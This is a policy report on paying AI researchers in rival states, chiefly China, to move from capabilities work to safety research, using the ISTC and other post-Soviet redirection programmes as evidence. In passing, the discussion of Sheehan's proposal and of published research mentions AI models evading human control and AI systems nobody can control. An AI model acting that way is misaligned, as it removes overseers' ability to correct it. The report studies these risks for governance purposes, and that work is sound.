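# Funding AI safety research in rival states to draw researchers away from capabilities work

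## What would it mean to redirect a rival state's AI researchers?

Redirection means paying specialists in a dangerous field to work on something less dangerous while they stay in their own country. The United States, Europe and Japan tried this on a large scale after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, paying nuclear, chemical, biological and missile scientists to do civilian research. A government or foundation worried about a rival state's artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle do the same by paying researchers there to work on making AI systems safer. China is the main case, because China and the United States together account for most of the world's AI progress, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025).

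Suppose a researcher at a Chinese laboratory trains stronger language models. A foundation abroad offers her two years' salary and computing time to study how models fail instead, such as by confidently giving false answers or helping users do something harmful. She accepts and stays in Beijing. Whether the foundation gets what it wanted depends on both the work she does next and what happens at her old laboratory after she leaves.

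Redirecting a researcher means moving her from capabilities research to safety research. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. A training method that produces the same model at half the computing cost counts. Safety research is technical work meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. One example is testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

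Redirected researchers usually apply the same skills to a different problem. Victor Vyshinsky, a specialist in fluid dynamics, tested cruise missiles in a wind tunnel in Moscow. After 1991 his team tried to sell a way of drying timber and then a way of predicting floods, but neither worked out. According to David Hoffman in Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010), the team then won Western support to study the air wakes that planes leave at civilian airports.

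The Beijing laboratory may replace the researcher. Net diversion is the capabilities work lost because of the funding, after counting replacements. If the new person is as good and starts within a month, net diversion is at most one month of work, although the foundation paid for two years.

Safety added is the safety work that would not have been done without the funding. If a Chinese university was about to pay for the same study, the foundation has added close to nothing, however good the study is.

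Fungibility is an institute's freedom to spend its own money elsewhere once an outside grant covers a cost. Suppose the foundation had picked a professor whose university already paid him to do safety research. The university could then spend the money it saved on his salary on capabilities research. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) describes a milder version at Soviet institutes. Western grants went straight to researchers so that directors could not take the money, but directors could still shift a grantee's other pay and research funds to keep incomes roughly equal among staff.

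### How redirection began

The Soviet state had funded nearly all Soviet science, and from the mid-1980s that funding shrank. The National Research Council reported that by 1996 many institutes received only 25 to 50 percent of their 1980 budgets, and salaries often went unpaid for months. Mid-level researchers commonly said they earned about $100 a month.

Western governments feared that some former Soviet weapons scientists would sell what they knew to Iran, Iraq, North Korea or terrorist groups. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* reports that Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told the US Senate in January 1992 that one or two thousand former Soviet citizens had the skills to design nuclear weapons. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, gives a wider count of 30,000 to 75,000 senior nuclear,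 chemical, biological and missile scientists.

In February 1992 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, visited Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories. Its scientific director gave him a list of products his staff could make if they had investors, including artificial diamonds, fibre optics and equipment for nuclear medicine. Three days later Baker and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which would fund civilian projects for former weapons scientists. Germany had first proposed such an international programme in 1991.

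The United States, Russia, the European Community and Japan signed the agreement in Moscow on 27 November 1992. Russia's parliament, the Supreme Soviet, debated it at length but had not ratified it when Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in October 1993. According to the National Research Council, members disliked giving foreign governments a role in Russian security and a say over Russian science. The four parties used a protocol to bring the agreement into effect provisionally, and the centre was officially established on 2 March 1994. A sister centre in Kiev began funding projects a year later. The Moscow office closed in 2015 after Russia decided to withdraw, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*.

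Before the Moscow centre opened, the United States, the European Community, Japan, Sweden, Canada and Switzerland had pledged more than $75 million, according to the *ISTC Fact Sheet*. Russia provided a rent-free building, utilities and security. By March 2001, funders had put $283.2 million into projects through the centre. About $127 million of that came from the US government, $98 million from the European Union, $36 million from Japan and less than $6 million from private firms, according to GAO figures. Each funder chose which projects to pay for instead of contributing to a common pool.

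### From proposal to payment

Anyone could propose a project under the ISTC's *Statute* (1994). A proposal had to name the project manager and set out the activities, expected results, location and costs. The Governing Board, on which the funders and Russia sat, could not approve a project without the consent of the government on whose territory the work would take place. Unless that government had already agreed, the centre's executive director had five days to send it the proposal. If it did not reply within 30 days, the director told the Board, which still could not approve the project without its consent.

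In practice, scientists usually sent proposals through their institutes to their own government first. That government also certified which participants were senior weapons scientists, and GAO found that the US State Department had no independent way to check. The host government therefore controlled which projects reached the funders and the evidence that those projects involved senior weapons scientists.

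The centre's scientific advisers reviewed each proposal, and the funders did their own reviews. For the US, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy looked for conflicts with US policy and possible military uses, while scientists at the national laboratories and elsewhere judged the research. State Department officials told GAO that one proposal, for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, was rejected because the same technology could launch several warheads. For the Moscow centre's March 2001 board meeting, the State Department considered 148 proposals, found that 92 met its criteria, and had money for 31.

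Each approved project had a written agreement with a work plan, a budget and a payment schedule. The institute could take no more than 10 percent for overheads. Scientists filled in timesheets, and their institutes sent in financial reports every quarter. After routine checks, the centre paid the scientists through their personal bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

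Staff from the centre visited each project at least once. They interviewed scientists in confidence, compared timesheets with the financial reports and looked at results. US Defense Department auditors checked a sample of 84 projects over 1999 and 2000. Both groups had to give 20 to 35 days' notice and could see only the project's own people, records and rooms.

This let the funders see fairly well what they had paid for, but almost nothing of the rest of a scientist's week. The agreements did not prohibit grantees from continuing other research for their institutes, including, in Russia, nuclear weapons research. In 1996 the National Research Council estimated that grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average.

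The ISTC could tolerate this because its main purpose was to keep weapons knowledge from reaching third countries. When American newspapers suggested that the grants were helping Russian military work, ISTC officials denied it and said the centre had never aimed to stop all weapons research inside the former Soviet Union. A physicist who split his week evenly between reactor safety and Russian warheads could still count as a success if the grant paid him enough that he had no reason to sell his skills to Iran.

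The AI proposal seeks to change what people work on at home. A funder who pays the Beijing researcher worries mainly about what she will build where she is, rather than about her taking her skills to a third country, so a contract on ISTC terms would leave the most important part of her week unmonitored. The National Research Council did also count it as a benefit of the Soviet grants that recipients might otherwise have kept designing weapons, though it called selling their expertise abroad worse. But even if those grants kept scientists from emigrating, an AI funder could learn little from that about whether a grant changes the work of someone who was never going to leave.

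### Three forms for AI

The simplest form is a grant. A government, company or foundation in the funding country pays a researcher or university group for a safety project with an agreed plan, and the researcher stays in their own country, as the ISTC's grantees did.

A joint safety institute would bring researchers from several countries into one organisation to work on a shared programme. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes one modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The institute would have its own computing power and engineers, and access to the models of leading AI developers.

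Scientist exchanges send researchers to work temporarily in each other's laboratories. From 1992, for example, the National Research Council ran a programme that let American scientists host colleagues from the former Soviet Union for joint applied research.

### Three benefits, which can come apart

Supporters can claim three different things for any of these.

One possible benefit of redirecting researchers is less capabilities work in the rival state. If enough skilled people move and their laboratories cannot replace them, the state's AI advances more slowly, which may leave more time for precautions. Net diversion measures this reduction, and if it is near zero, the benefit does not occur.

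Redirecting researchers could also produce more safety work, which could be worth having even if nobody's AI slows down, because safety methods can spread. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if one state finds and shares a method for alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, other states are likely to adopt it. On that view, a funder gains from a good result in Beijing much as it would from one in London. But the gain may be smaller than the number of funded projects suggests. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a collaborative safety project could weaken leading laboratories' incentive to do their own safety research, and any research they dropped would offset some of the gain.

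The last benefit is contact that lets each side see what the other is doing. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify nuclear agreements, including in the Joint Verification Experiment. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits that work with helping arms control. The collaboration did not require anyone to give up weapons work. Contact is also the benefit that a rival's security service is most likely to call spying.

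A grant can fund more researchers than it draws away from capabilities work. Suppose a foundation pays 100 researchers in China to spend half their time on safety research. Sixty of them would otherwise have spent that time training stronger models. The other forty are academics who would have spent it on safety research anyway, at their universities' expense.

- The grants take 30 researcher-years out of capabilities work each year (half of 60). If the laboratories make up 24 of those with new hires, net diversion is 6.
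- The foundation can report 50 researcher-years of safety work. The academics would have done 20 of them without the grant, so safety added is 30.
- The universities no longer have to pay for those 20 years. If they put half of the savings into capabilities research and half into new buildings, they add 10 researcher-years of capabilities work, against the 6 that the laboratories lost.

On these numbers, the programme has produced a good deal of safety research but left China with slightly more capabilities research than before. A funder who wanted safety results might be pleased, but not funding the programme would have done more to slow a rival down.

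A grant might also cause net diversion without adding any safety research. This would happen if a laboratory lost someone it could not replace, while the grant paid for a study that a Chinese funder would have supported anyway. Short exchange visits might teach each side a lot about the other's methods without changing how many people work on safety or capabilities.

The post-Soviet programmes ran into a version of this problem. The Arms Control Association's *Retooling Efforts to Stop the Proliferation of WMD Expertise* distinguishes "engagement", meaning joint projects that give scientists a short-term income, from redirection in a stricter sense, meaning permanent jobs outside the weapons complex. The science centres and a similar US Energy Department programme moved back and forth between the two goals. Managers of the Energy Department programme came to defend engagement partly by arguing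 that it helped the United States understand what was happening in the Russian nuclear complex. But engagement also attracted younger experts who welcomed temporary collaboration and fully expected to stay in weapons work. They made useful contacts, and they raised the number of engaged scientists that the programmes reported to Congress.

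## Who has proposed paying for safety research across rival states, and how?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan to do for AI researchers what the ISTC did for Soviet weapons scientists. Such a plan would have to specify who qualifies, who confirms that they did capabilities research, what they would earn and what they would have to give up. People have proposed parts of the idea separately. Chinese and Western scientists have called for international safety funds, a policy writer has sketched an institute that Washington and Beijing would fund jointly, and others want to persuade capabilities researchers to change fields. None of these proposals would pay a rival state's capabilities researchers to switch to safety work in their own country.

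Writers on AI governance often borrow from nuclear history, but mostly not from efforts like the ISTC, which gave weapons scientists other work. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), nuclear models feature most in proposals for safety standards, monitoring, safeguards and verification.

### International safety funds

The funding proposal with the clearest Chinese support came from the third International Dialogue on AI Safety, held in Venice in 2024. The dialogues bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Gardels reported in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the group asked states, philanthropists, companies and experts to support independent research through Global AI Safety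 and Verification Funds.

The funds would pay for basic safety research and for verification methods, which check claims about an AI system without exposing its owner's secrets. A government could use these methods to confirm a developer's test results, and later one state might use them to check another's claims. For example, China could declare that a laboratory in Shanghai had trained one very large model that year, and the United States could confirm it without learning how the model worked.

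The scientists wanted the funds to grow until they equalled a third of spending on AI research and development. If the world spent $90 billion a year on AI research and development, the funds would need $30 billion a year, roughly a hundred times what funders put into ISTC projects in its first seven years. The scientists did not say how the payers would split the cost, who would run the funds or whether an employee of a Chinese AI company could apply.

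In an earlier statement, Chinese and Western scientists used the same fraction differently. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their own AI research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety and governance research in at least the same proportion (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

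Developers could meet the request with or without cutting capabilities work. A company that spends $8 billion a year on capabilities research and $1 billion on safety could bring safety to one third of the total by moving $2 billion across, which would leave $6 billion for capabilities. It could also keep spending $8 billion on capabilities and raise its safety spending to $4 billion. A company in a race would probably prefer the second option if it could afford it.

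Neither statement includes a requirement that recipients have a background in capabilities research or stop doing it. A fund that chooses safety proposals on merit alone may mostly pay people who already work on safety. The ISTC at least asked for evidence that its grantees had worked on weapons, even if the evidence came from their own government.

Yao is also a leading figure in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CnAISDA, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes other countries have set up to test and study advanced models. An international fund might therefore find a sympathetic partner there, though Yao's participation in the Venice meeting does not commit the association or the Chinese government.

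### Joint institutes

In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest, Anthony De Luca-Baratta proposed an International AI Safety Institute that the United States and China would fund together. It would hire leading researchers from around the world to work on alignment. He modeled it on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the United States and the Soviet Union founded in 1972, while the United States was fighting Soviet-aligned North Vietnam. He also proposed a weaker version, in which each government funds safety grants in its own country and the researchers meet at an annual conference.

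De Luca-Baratta argues that this requires little trust. IIASA did no secret research, and spying never became a major problem there. He expects the same of a joint safety institute because most alignment research already appears in journals. That seems right for work that needs only published methods and freely available models, but less convincing for studies of a company's newest unreleased model. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also points out that safety findings have in a few cases helped developers build more efficient systems.

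He also expects the two countries to keep competing to build better AI. His institute would add safety research without asking either side to do less capabilities work.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests giving laboratories' safety researchers dual appointments or advisory posts at a joint institute, so that the institute does not weaken the laboratories' own safety research. This would keep the laboratories involved, but it would not draw anyone away from capabilities work, because the appointees would already be working on safety.

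The most detailed plan for an international AI institute leaves out China. In March 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI recommended a Multilateral AI Research Institute, and in May 2022 *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, explained how it could work. The United States would pay the start-up costs and house the institute at an American university. Member governments would then contribute money, hardware, data or staff according to their means, and an independent academic committee would choose the projects.

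Zhang and colleagues want "like-minded" members who share democratic values, and they present the institute partly as an answer to authoritarian uses of AI, though they do not exclude China by name. They list nine countries whose existing ties with the United States would make them convenient partners: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Members could later admit other countries or work with outsiders on particular projects. A Chinese university might conceivably join a project that way, but it seems very unlikely that the Chinese government would sign the founding agreement.

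Safety would also be only part of the institute's work. Zhang and colleagues give two examples of basic research: model designs that handle long-range dependencies, such as links between distant parts of a text, and methods of learning from far less training data. Both would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build, so even if China could join, some of its researchers would go there to do capabilities research.

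One funding method in the blueprint might suit two rivals better. The United States has set up binational science foundations with Israel since the 1970s. Both governments contribute equally to an endowment, a board with equal membership from each country sets policy, and the interest funds joint teams of scientists. If the United States and China each put in $500 million and the endowment earned 4 percent a year, the interest could fund $40 million in grants annually without new money from either government. However, the endowment of the US–Israel Binational Science Foundation has not increased since 1984, and Zhang and colleagues report that the foundation struggles to keep up with research costs.

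Other writers would create a joint laboratory by treaty and restrict what national laboratories can do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe several versions:

- Tolga Bilge's Joint AI Safety Laboratory would have the sole right to train models using more than 10²³ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that measure the size of a training run. It would also study alignment. Nobody, including the joint laboratory, could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 250 times the first limit.
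- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ operations for a Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.
- Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for an international laboratory, without setting a number of operations.

These plans aim to reduce capabilities work in rival states by forbidding large training runs. Salaries would matter only for staffing the joint laboratory. A ban could still make it easier to draw researchers into safety work. The ISTC found willing applicants partly because the money for their old work had run out, and a researcher in Shanghai whose laboratory could no longer train large models might be willing to apply for a safety grant for the same reason.

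### A joint laboratory to build better AI

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose pooling the two countries' researchers in the world's best AI laboratory, backed by both governments. Their purpose is nearly the opposite of drawing researchers away from capabilities work. The lab, perhaps formed by merging leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would offer the highest pay and have the most computing power. Each country would get its own version of the same underlying model and roughly half of the computing power for running it.

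Their argument starts from the fear that whichever country builds the most powerful AI first could dominate the other militarily. The two countries could remove that fear by sharing their best models, since copying a finished model costs almost nothing, but either could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. If the joint laboratory stayed ahead of every other, each government would know it already had the best model.

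This works only while the joint laboratory stays ahead, so it would have to recruit the best capabilities researchers from both countries and keep them on capabilities work. Goldstein and Salib still expect it to improve safety, because two governments that no longer feared losing a race could be more careful. In their view, hiring a few researchers away from a Beijing laboratory would not end the race, and might make it worse if the Chinese government thought the purpose was to hold China back.

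### Exchanges and shared results

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would bring researchers together without creating a common fund. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more scientists and engineers in unofficial and semi-official dialogues, with US national laboratories playing a key role. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a government developing verification technology could work with similar projects abroad, since every country gains if others adopt it. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that US senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together in April 2026 to discuss how the two countries could cooperate.

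In September 2026 Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter *Sinocism*, proposed a permanent US–China dialogue that would meet four times a year, preferably in Switzerland. He drafted the plan with the AI model Astra and said he doubted the politics would allow it. Officials would lead the dialogue, and scientists from laboratories and universities would advise each side. It would include technical exchanges and "joint research where appropriate".

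In the same month, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling AI models. It also called for a working group of officials, scientists, companies and non-governmental groups to discuss slowing development of the most advanced AI. Publishing research would not move anyone to a different job, so any fall in capabilities work would come from those talks.

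The Center for American Progress argues that keeping safety methods secret brings no lasting advantage, because it makes other countries more likely to build an AI system that nobody can control. It suggests the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not, since Chinese developers could use the methods in models they release publicly. If that is right, a foundation could make Chinese models safer without hiring anyone in China. But someone at the Chinese developer would still need the time and skill to apply the published work, and a grant might pay for that person.

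Rival states have worked together on nuclear safety and security before while keeping some information secret. From 1994 to 1999, American and Chinese nuclear scientists collaborated on storing and monitoring fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb. American and Russian scientists ran a similar exchange on warhead safety and security from 1994 to 2005. They agreed on security rules in advance and shared procedures and general techniques, but not specific designs.

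INTELSAT and the Advanced Encryption Standard are two more models. INTELSAT, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, helped countries build ground stations but kept control of launches, because launch pads could also be used for ballistic missiles. Cryptographers around the world publicly examined competing designs for the Advanced Encryption Standard, which gave users more reason to trust the result.

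An AI exchange could follow these examples by sharing test procedures and early versions of safety techniques, and by using models well behind the most advanced ones. The history suggests that rivals can trade useful safety knowledge without giving away everything else. It offers little evidence about redirecting researchers, though, because none of these programmes tried to move scientists away from sensitive work.

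China's recent initiatives have concentrated on talks, rules and standards. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Financial Express' *US vs China AI race enters new phase* lists development strategies, governance rules and technical standards among its areas of work. Paying researchers would go considerably further. Tsinghua CISS, a policy centre at Tsinghua University, has called for high-level talks with the United States to include AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, the two governments agreed in September to keep talking, but the proposal they discussed was for incident alerts rather than research funding.

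### Safety work in parallel

The main alternative to a shared fund is for each country to do its own safety work and share selected results with the other. Sheehan (2026) calls this "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. He starts from the premise that each government will make the most important decisions about AI domestically, based on its own interests.

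This makes foreign grants easier to lose than parallel work. A government that tests AI models because it fears for its own security has a reason to continue even if relations with its rival collapse. By contrast, the ISTC's Moscow office closed after Russia decided to withdraw, regardless of what Russian scientists may have wanted.

Domestic authorities also have more power over the companies that build AI than foreign funders do. Sheehan describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing, which regulators have extended as the technology has changed. A foreign foundation can pay a professor in Beijing to develop a better test but cannot require a Chinese company to use it.

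Under Sheehan's plan, the two countries would share information about emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. He accepts that some of this would help a rival build better systems. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks each country would probably want even its adversary to have it. If technical details seemed too risky to share, experts could discuss their general approach to testing.

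Sheehan expects the United States and China to learn from each other. American researchers have worked on the safety of advanced models for longer, but Chinese researchers have been inventive with far less computing power and may make the next breakthrough. China has also run detailed AI regulations for several years, and Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from how they work without copying their restrictions on speech.

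The exchanges would also show each side how seriously the other takes a danger. Suppose a Chinese official claims that laboratories there test whether their models could help with biological weapons. An American expert could ask which tests they use and what result would stop a release. A detailed answer would show that somebody had thought about the problem, though it would not prove that anyone would act on it. Sheehan argues that without such information, leaders will assume the other side is racing ahead without precautions.

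He would not let China offer safety work in exchange for weaker US controls on chip exports, because he thinks a government would do such work half-heartedly if it were a concession. Redirection raises a similar worry, because a researcher who takes a safety grant only for the salary may do no more than the contract requires.

Sheehan admits that parallel work might not be enough. It depends on each country choosing to fund enough of its own research, and he describes technical research on the safety of advanced AI as relatively new in China. A foreign grant could be most valuable there if it paid for a subject that Chinese funders had neglected. Parallel work also doesn't curb capabilities research, since Sheehan expects both countries to keep advancing the technology while they try to reduce its risks.

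### Which benefits the proposals promise

| Proposal | Less capabilities work | More safety work | Contact between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice funds (Gardels) | Not promised | Main purpose | Through joint work on verification |
| Joint US–China institute (The National Interest) | No, competition continues | Main purpose | Yes |
| Multilateral institute (Zhang and colleagues) | No, it would fund some | Part of its work | Mainly among allies |
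| Treaty laboratories (Scholefield and colleagues) | Yes, by limiting training | Yes | Yes |
| Joint frontier laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | No, it would fund more | Indirectly, by ending the race | Yes |
| Permanent dialogue (Bishop) | No, competition continues | Possibly, through joint research | Main purpose |
| Published safety research (Center for American Progress) | Only through separate talks on slowing AI | Yes, if others use it | Yes |
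| Safety in parallel (Sheehan) | No, development continues | Yes | Yes |

Only the treaty laboratories come with a definite limit on capabilities work, which governments would have to enforce. The other proposals mostly rest on the hope that more safety research, or better contact between rivals, would be worth having even while AI development continues at full speed.

Some people worried about human extinction want to move large numbers of capabilities researchers into safety work through personal conversations, fellowships, mentoring and efforts to make safety research more prestigious. But they would recruit from everywhere, starting with whoever is easiest to reach, and have not designed a programme for a rival state.

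Even a successful recruitment drive might slow capabilities work much less than it helps safety. Suppose 100,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety. Moving 1,000 people from capabilities to safety would shrink the first group by 1 percent and double the second. The effect on capabilities could be much larger if a few hundred people made most of the progress and the recruits came from that group.

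## Did Western grants change what Soviet weapons scientists did?

Western grants probably kept many Soviet scientists in civilian research during the 1990s, when their governments had stopped paying for most of it. It is much less clear whether the grants also reduced weapons research, because nobody seems to have measured that.

From 1991 through 2008 the United States spent more than $1.2 billion trying to stop Soviet weapons expertise from spreading. Weiner (2011), in *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*, reviews four American programmes meant to create jobs for weapons scientists. US funding provided temporary salaries for thousands of people, some of whom had little or no other income, and kept some institutes open. But few attempts to create permanent civilian jobs succeeded, and the programmes did not redirect significant parts of the weapons complex.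 Weiner mainly blames the US government. In her view the Departments of Defense, Energy and State each defined the task to suit their own needs, and would have fallen short even with more money and full Russian cooperation.

### Would they work for Iran or North Korea?

In 2002 and 2003 Deborah Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005).

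Scientists with Western grants were less willing to work in rogue states. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a lecture by Ball, reports that 12 percent of grant recipients were willing, compared with 25 percent of the other scientists surveyed. Half the sample had received a Western grant, 38 percent had never applied for one, and 12 percent had applied without success. Ball concluded that the programmes worked.

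If the grants caused the whole difference, about 13 of every 100 scientists who received one changed their minds because of it. Another 75 would have refused to go anyway, and 12 were still willing. That could be a good result for a programme meant to keep bomb designers out of Iran, where even one might do great harm. It would be less impressive for a funder trying to slow down a field with thousands of researchers.

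The grants may not have caused the whole difference, because recipients were not chosen at random. A scientist who applied for a Western grant may already have had friends in Western laboratories, or published work that gave her other options. She might have turned down a job in North Korea even without the money. Rejected applicants would make a fairer comparison, since they also wanted to work with the West. But there were only about 72 of them, and the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied.

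In their conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, Ball and Gerber found that Russian grants did not make scientists less willing to work in the four countries. If any extra income were enough, Russian grants should have helped too. Perhaps Western grants were larger, or contact with foreign colleagues mattered more than the money. Western reviewers may also have picked different people. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

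The survey also left out some of the scientists whom Western governments worried about most. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which oversaw Russia's nuclear weapons institutes, refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so they surveyed scientists elsewhere whose fields could contribute to weapons. Within that sample, people who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing to go than their colleagues.

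Answers to a hypothetical question are also a weak guide to what people will do. Saying you would consider a job doesn't commit you to taking it, and a chemist who imagined teaching in Tehran might have said yes with no intention of making weapons. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reported that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by then. Tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for work as traders and handymen in Russian cities.

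The US State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme to evaluate the programme's own grants. The sponsor therefore had an interest in favourable results, and Ball and Gerber end their conference paper by urging the United States to keep funding the work. This is a reason to want independent confirmation of the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

In the survey, 61% of respondents said Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. This was the survey's closest measure of redirection, but it covered Russian scientists in general rather than the respondents' own work. More civilian work also does not have to mean less military work, since scientists whose laboratories had run out of money might have had spare time.

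### A natural experiment with $500 grants

Grants from the financier George Soros offer better evidence of cause and effect, although they were not aimed at weapons scientists. In December 1992 Soros promised $100 million to support science in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation began with emergency payments of $500, about a year's salary for a scientist there. Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied what happened to the more than 28,000 scientists who received the money. The detailed figures below come from Ganguli's 2011 working paper of the same title.

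Soros wanted to pay people quickly, so the foundation used a simple rule. Applicants needed at least three publications since 1988 in journals on an approved list. They also had to sign a statement that they intended to spend most of 1993 on their research, but nobody checked whether they did.

The publication rule created a natural experiment because it separated similar scientists arbitrarily, much as a coin toss would. Suppose two physicists in Moscow each published two papers in 1992 and one earlier paper, but only one of them qualified for a grant because her earlier paper appeared in 1988 and the other's in 1987. They are probably about equally good at physics, so if their careers later diverge, the grant is a likely reason.

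Ganguli compared 543 scientists just inside the eligibility line with 386 just outside it. From 1994 to 1997, those inside published an average of 1.97 papers and those outside published 1.65, a difference of 0.32. That difference understates the effect of a grant, because many eligible scientists never applied. Ganguli could match 26 percent of those inside the line to a grant. She matched 11 percent of those outside it, partly because the original applications no longer exist and names are hard to match. If the 15-point gap in matched grants accounts for the whole difference in papers, each grant led to about 2.1 more papers (0.32 ÷ 0.15).

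Her own estimate, which uses a wider range of years and adjusts for the length of each scientist's career, is 1.9 more papers per grant. Scientists who just missed the cut-off published 1.7 on average, so she writes that the grants more than doubled publications "on the margin", meaning among scientists near the cut-off. She estimates the cost at roughly $100 per additional paper.

The grants also kept people in science, which Ganguli measures by whether they were still publishing. About half of the scientists who narrowly missed qualifying for a grant published anything from 1998 to 2002. Receiving a grant raised the chance of publishing in those years by about 41 percentage points. It seems surprising that $500 could matter so many years later, but Ganguli suggests that it may have helped people through the worst of the crisis, kept them in touch with other researchers, or persuaded them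 that more funding would come.

These estimates are uncertain because dividing by a number as small as 0.15 magnifies any error in the records. Ganguli also compared the same scientists' output before and after 1993, and estimated that eligibility raised publications by about 20 percent a year. She treats this as a lower bound because the estimate includes eligible scientists who never received the money.

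The foundation gave another $1,000 to each of about 2,000 leading scientists to share with their research teams. Ganguli compared these team leaders with similar scientists who had narrowly missed out. The leaders published about 8 percent more, but were no more likely to stay in science, probably because people that successful would have stayed anyway. They were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. A funder who wants to recruit the best AI researchers may learn more from these leaders than from the scientists near the $500 cut-off, who were not publishing much.

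Ganguli's data don't cover weapons work. Most of the scientists did basic research and qualified for grants through their published papers. Secret weapons research would not appear in a database of journal articles, and a scientist who stopped publishing may have gone abroad, gone into business or moved to a classified project.

Keeping people in science could work against a funder who wants less weapons research. A warhead designer who leaves his institute to repair kitchens, like some of the people Schweitzer describes, has stopped designing warheads at no cost to a funder. If a Western grant persuades him to stay, he keeps his skills and remains close to his old project. The grant was still worth the money if he might otherwise have gone to work for Iran, but AI funders are not mainly worried about emigration.

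### Who received the money

The US Energy Department started its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research and eventually find them jobs in private companies. By April 2007 it claimed to have supported more than 16,770 people and created 2,790 lasting jobs.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked those claims in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007). It obtained complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants. More than half of the participants (3,472) had not claimed any experience with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. They received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to participants.

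The Department's rules required at least 60 percent of the people on each project to have Soviet-era weapons experience, and 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Officials at some of the American laboratories running the projects thought the minimum was lower, and an official at one did not know there was a minimum. Staff lists also changed after the Department had approved them. The proposal for one project to find new biologically active compounds listed 27 people, but the project eventually paid 152. GAO found no sign that the Department had checked the newcomers.

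GAO chose its projects by judgement instead of at random, so the proportion without weapons experience could be higher or lower across the whole programme. It also had to rely on participants' own declarations. Some may not have reported secret work, while institutes that wanted the money had a reason to exaggerate their staff's weapons experience.

In one case, an American laboratory official was confident that a Russian institute had worked on Soviet biological weapons. When GAO visited, the Russian project leader said neither he nor the institute ever had. The Department then cancelled the $250,000 project. In another case, Defense Department auditors found that 90 percent of the people on a project had no weapons experience. The American laboratory in charge insisted the auditors were wrong, saying the scientists had been told not to discuss their past.

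The programme also paid people who were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The payment records included 972 participants born in 1970 or later, who were at most about 21 when the Soviet Union broke up. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

A grant can fund good civilian research without drawing anyone out of weapons work. Suppose a weapons institute wins a grant to develop pollution sensors, hires four new graduates for the project, and leaves its warhead designers where they are. The funder gets its sensors and can report that it supported four scientists at a weapons institute, even though the grant diverted no one from weapons work. A Chinese AI laboratory could likewise use a foreign safety grant to hire new staff while the people training its models carried on as before.

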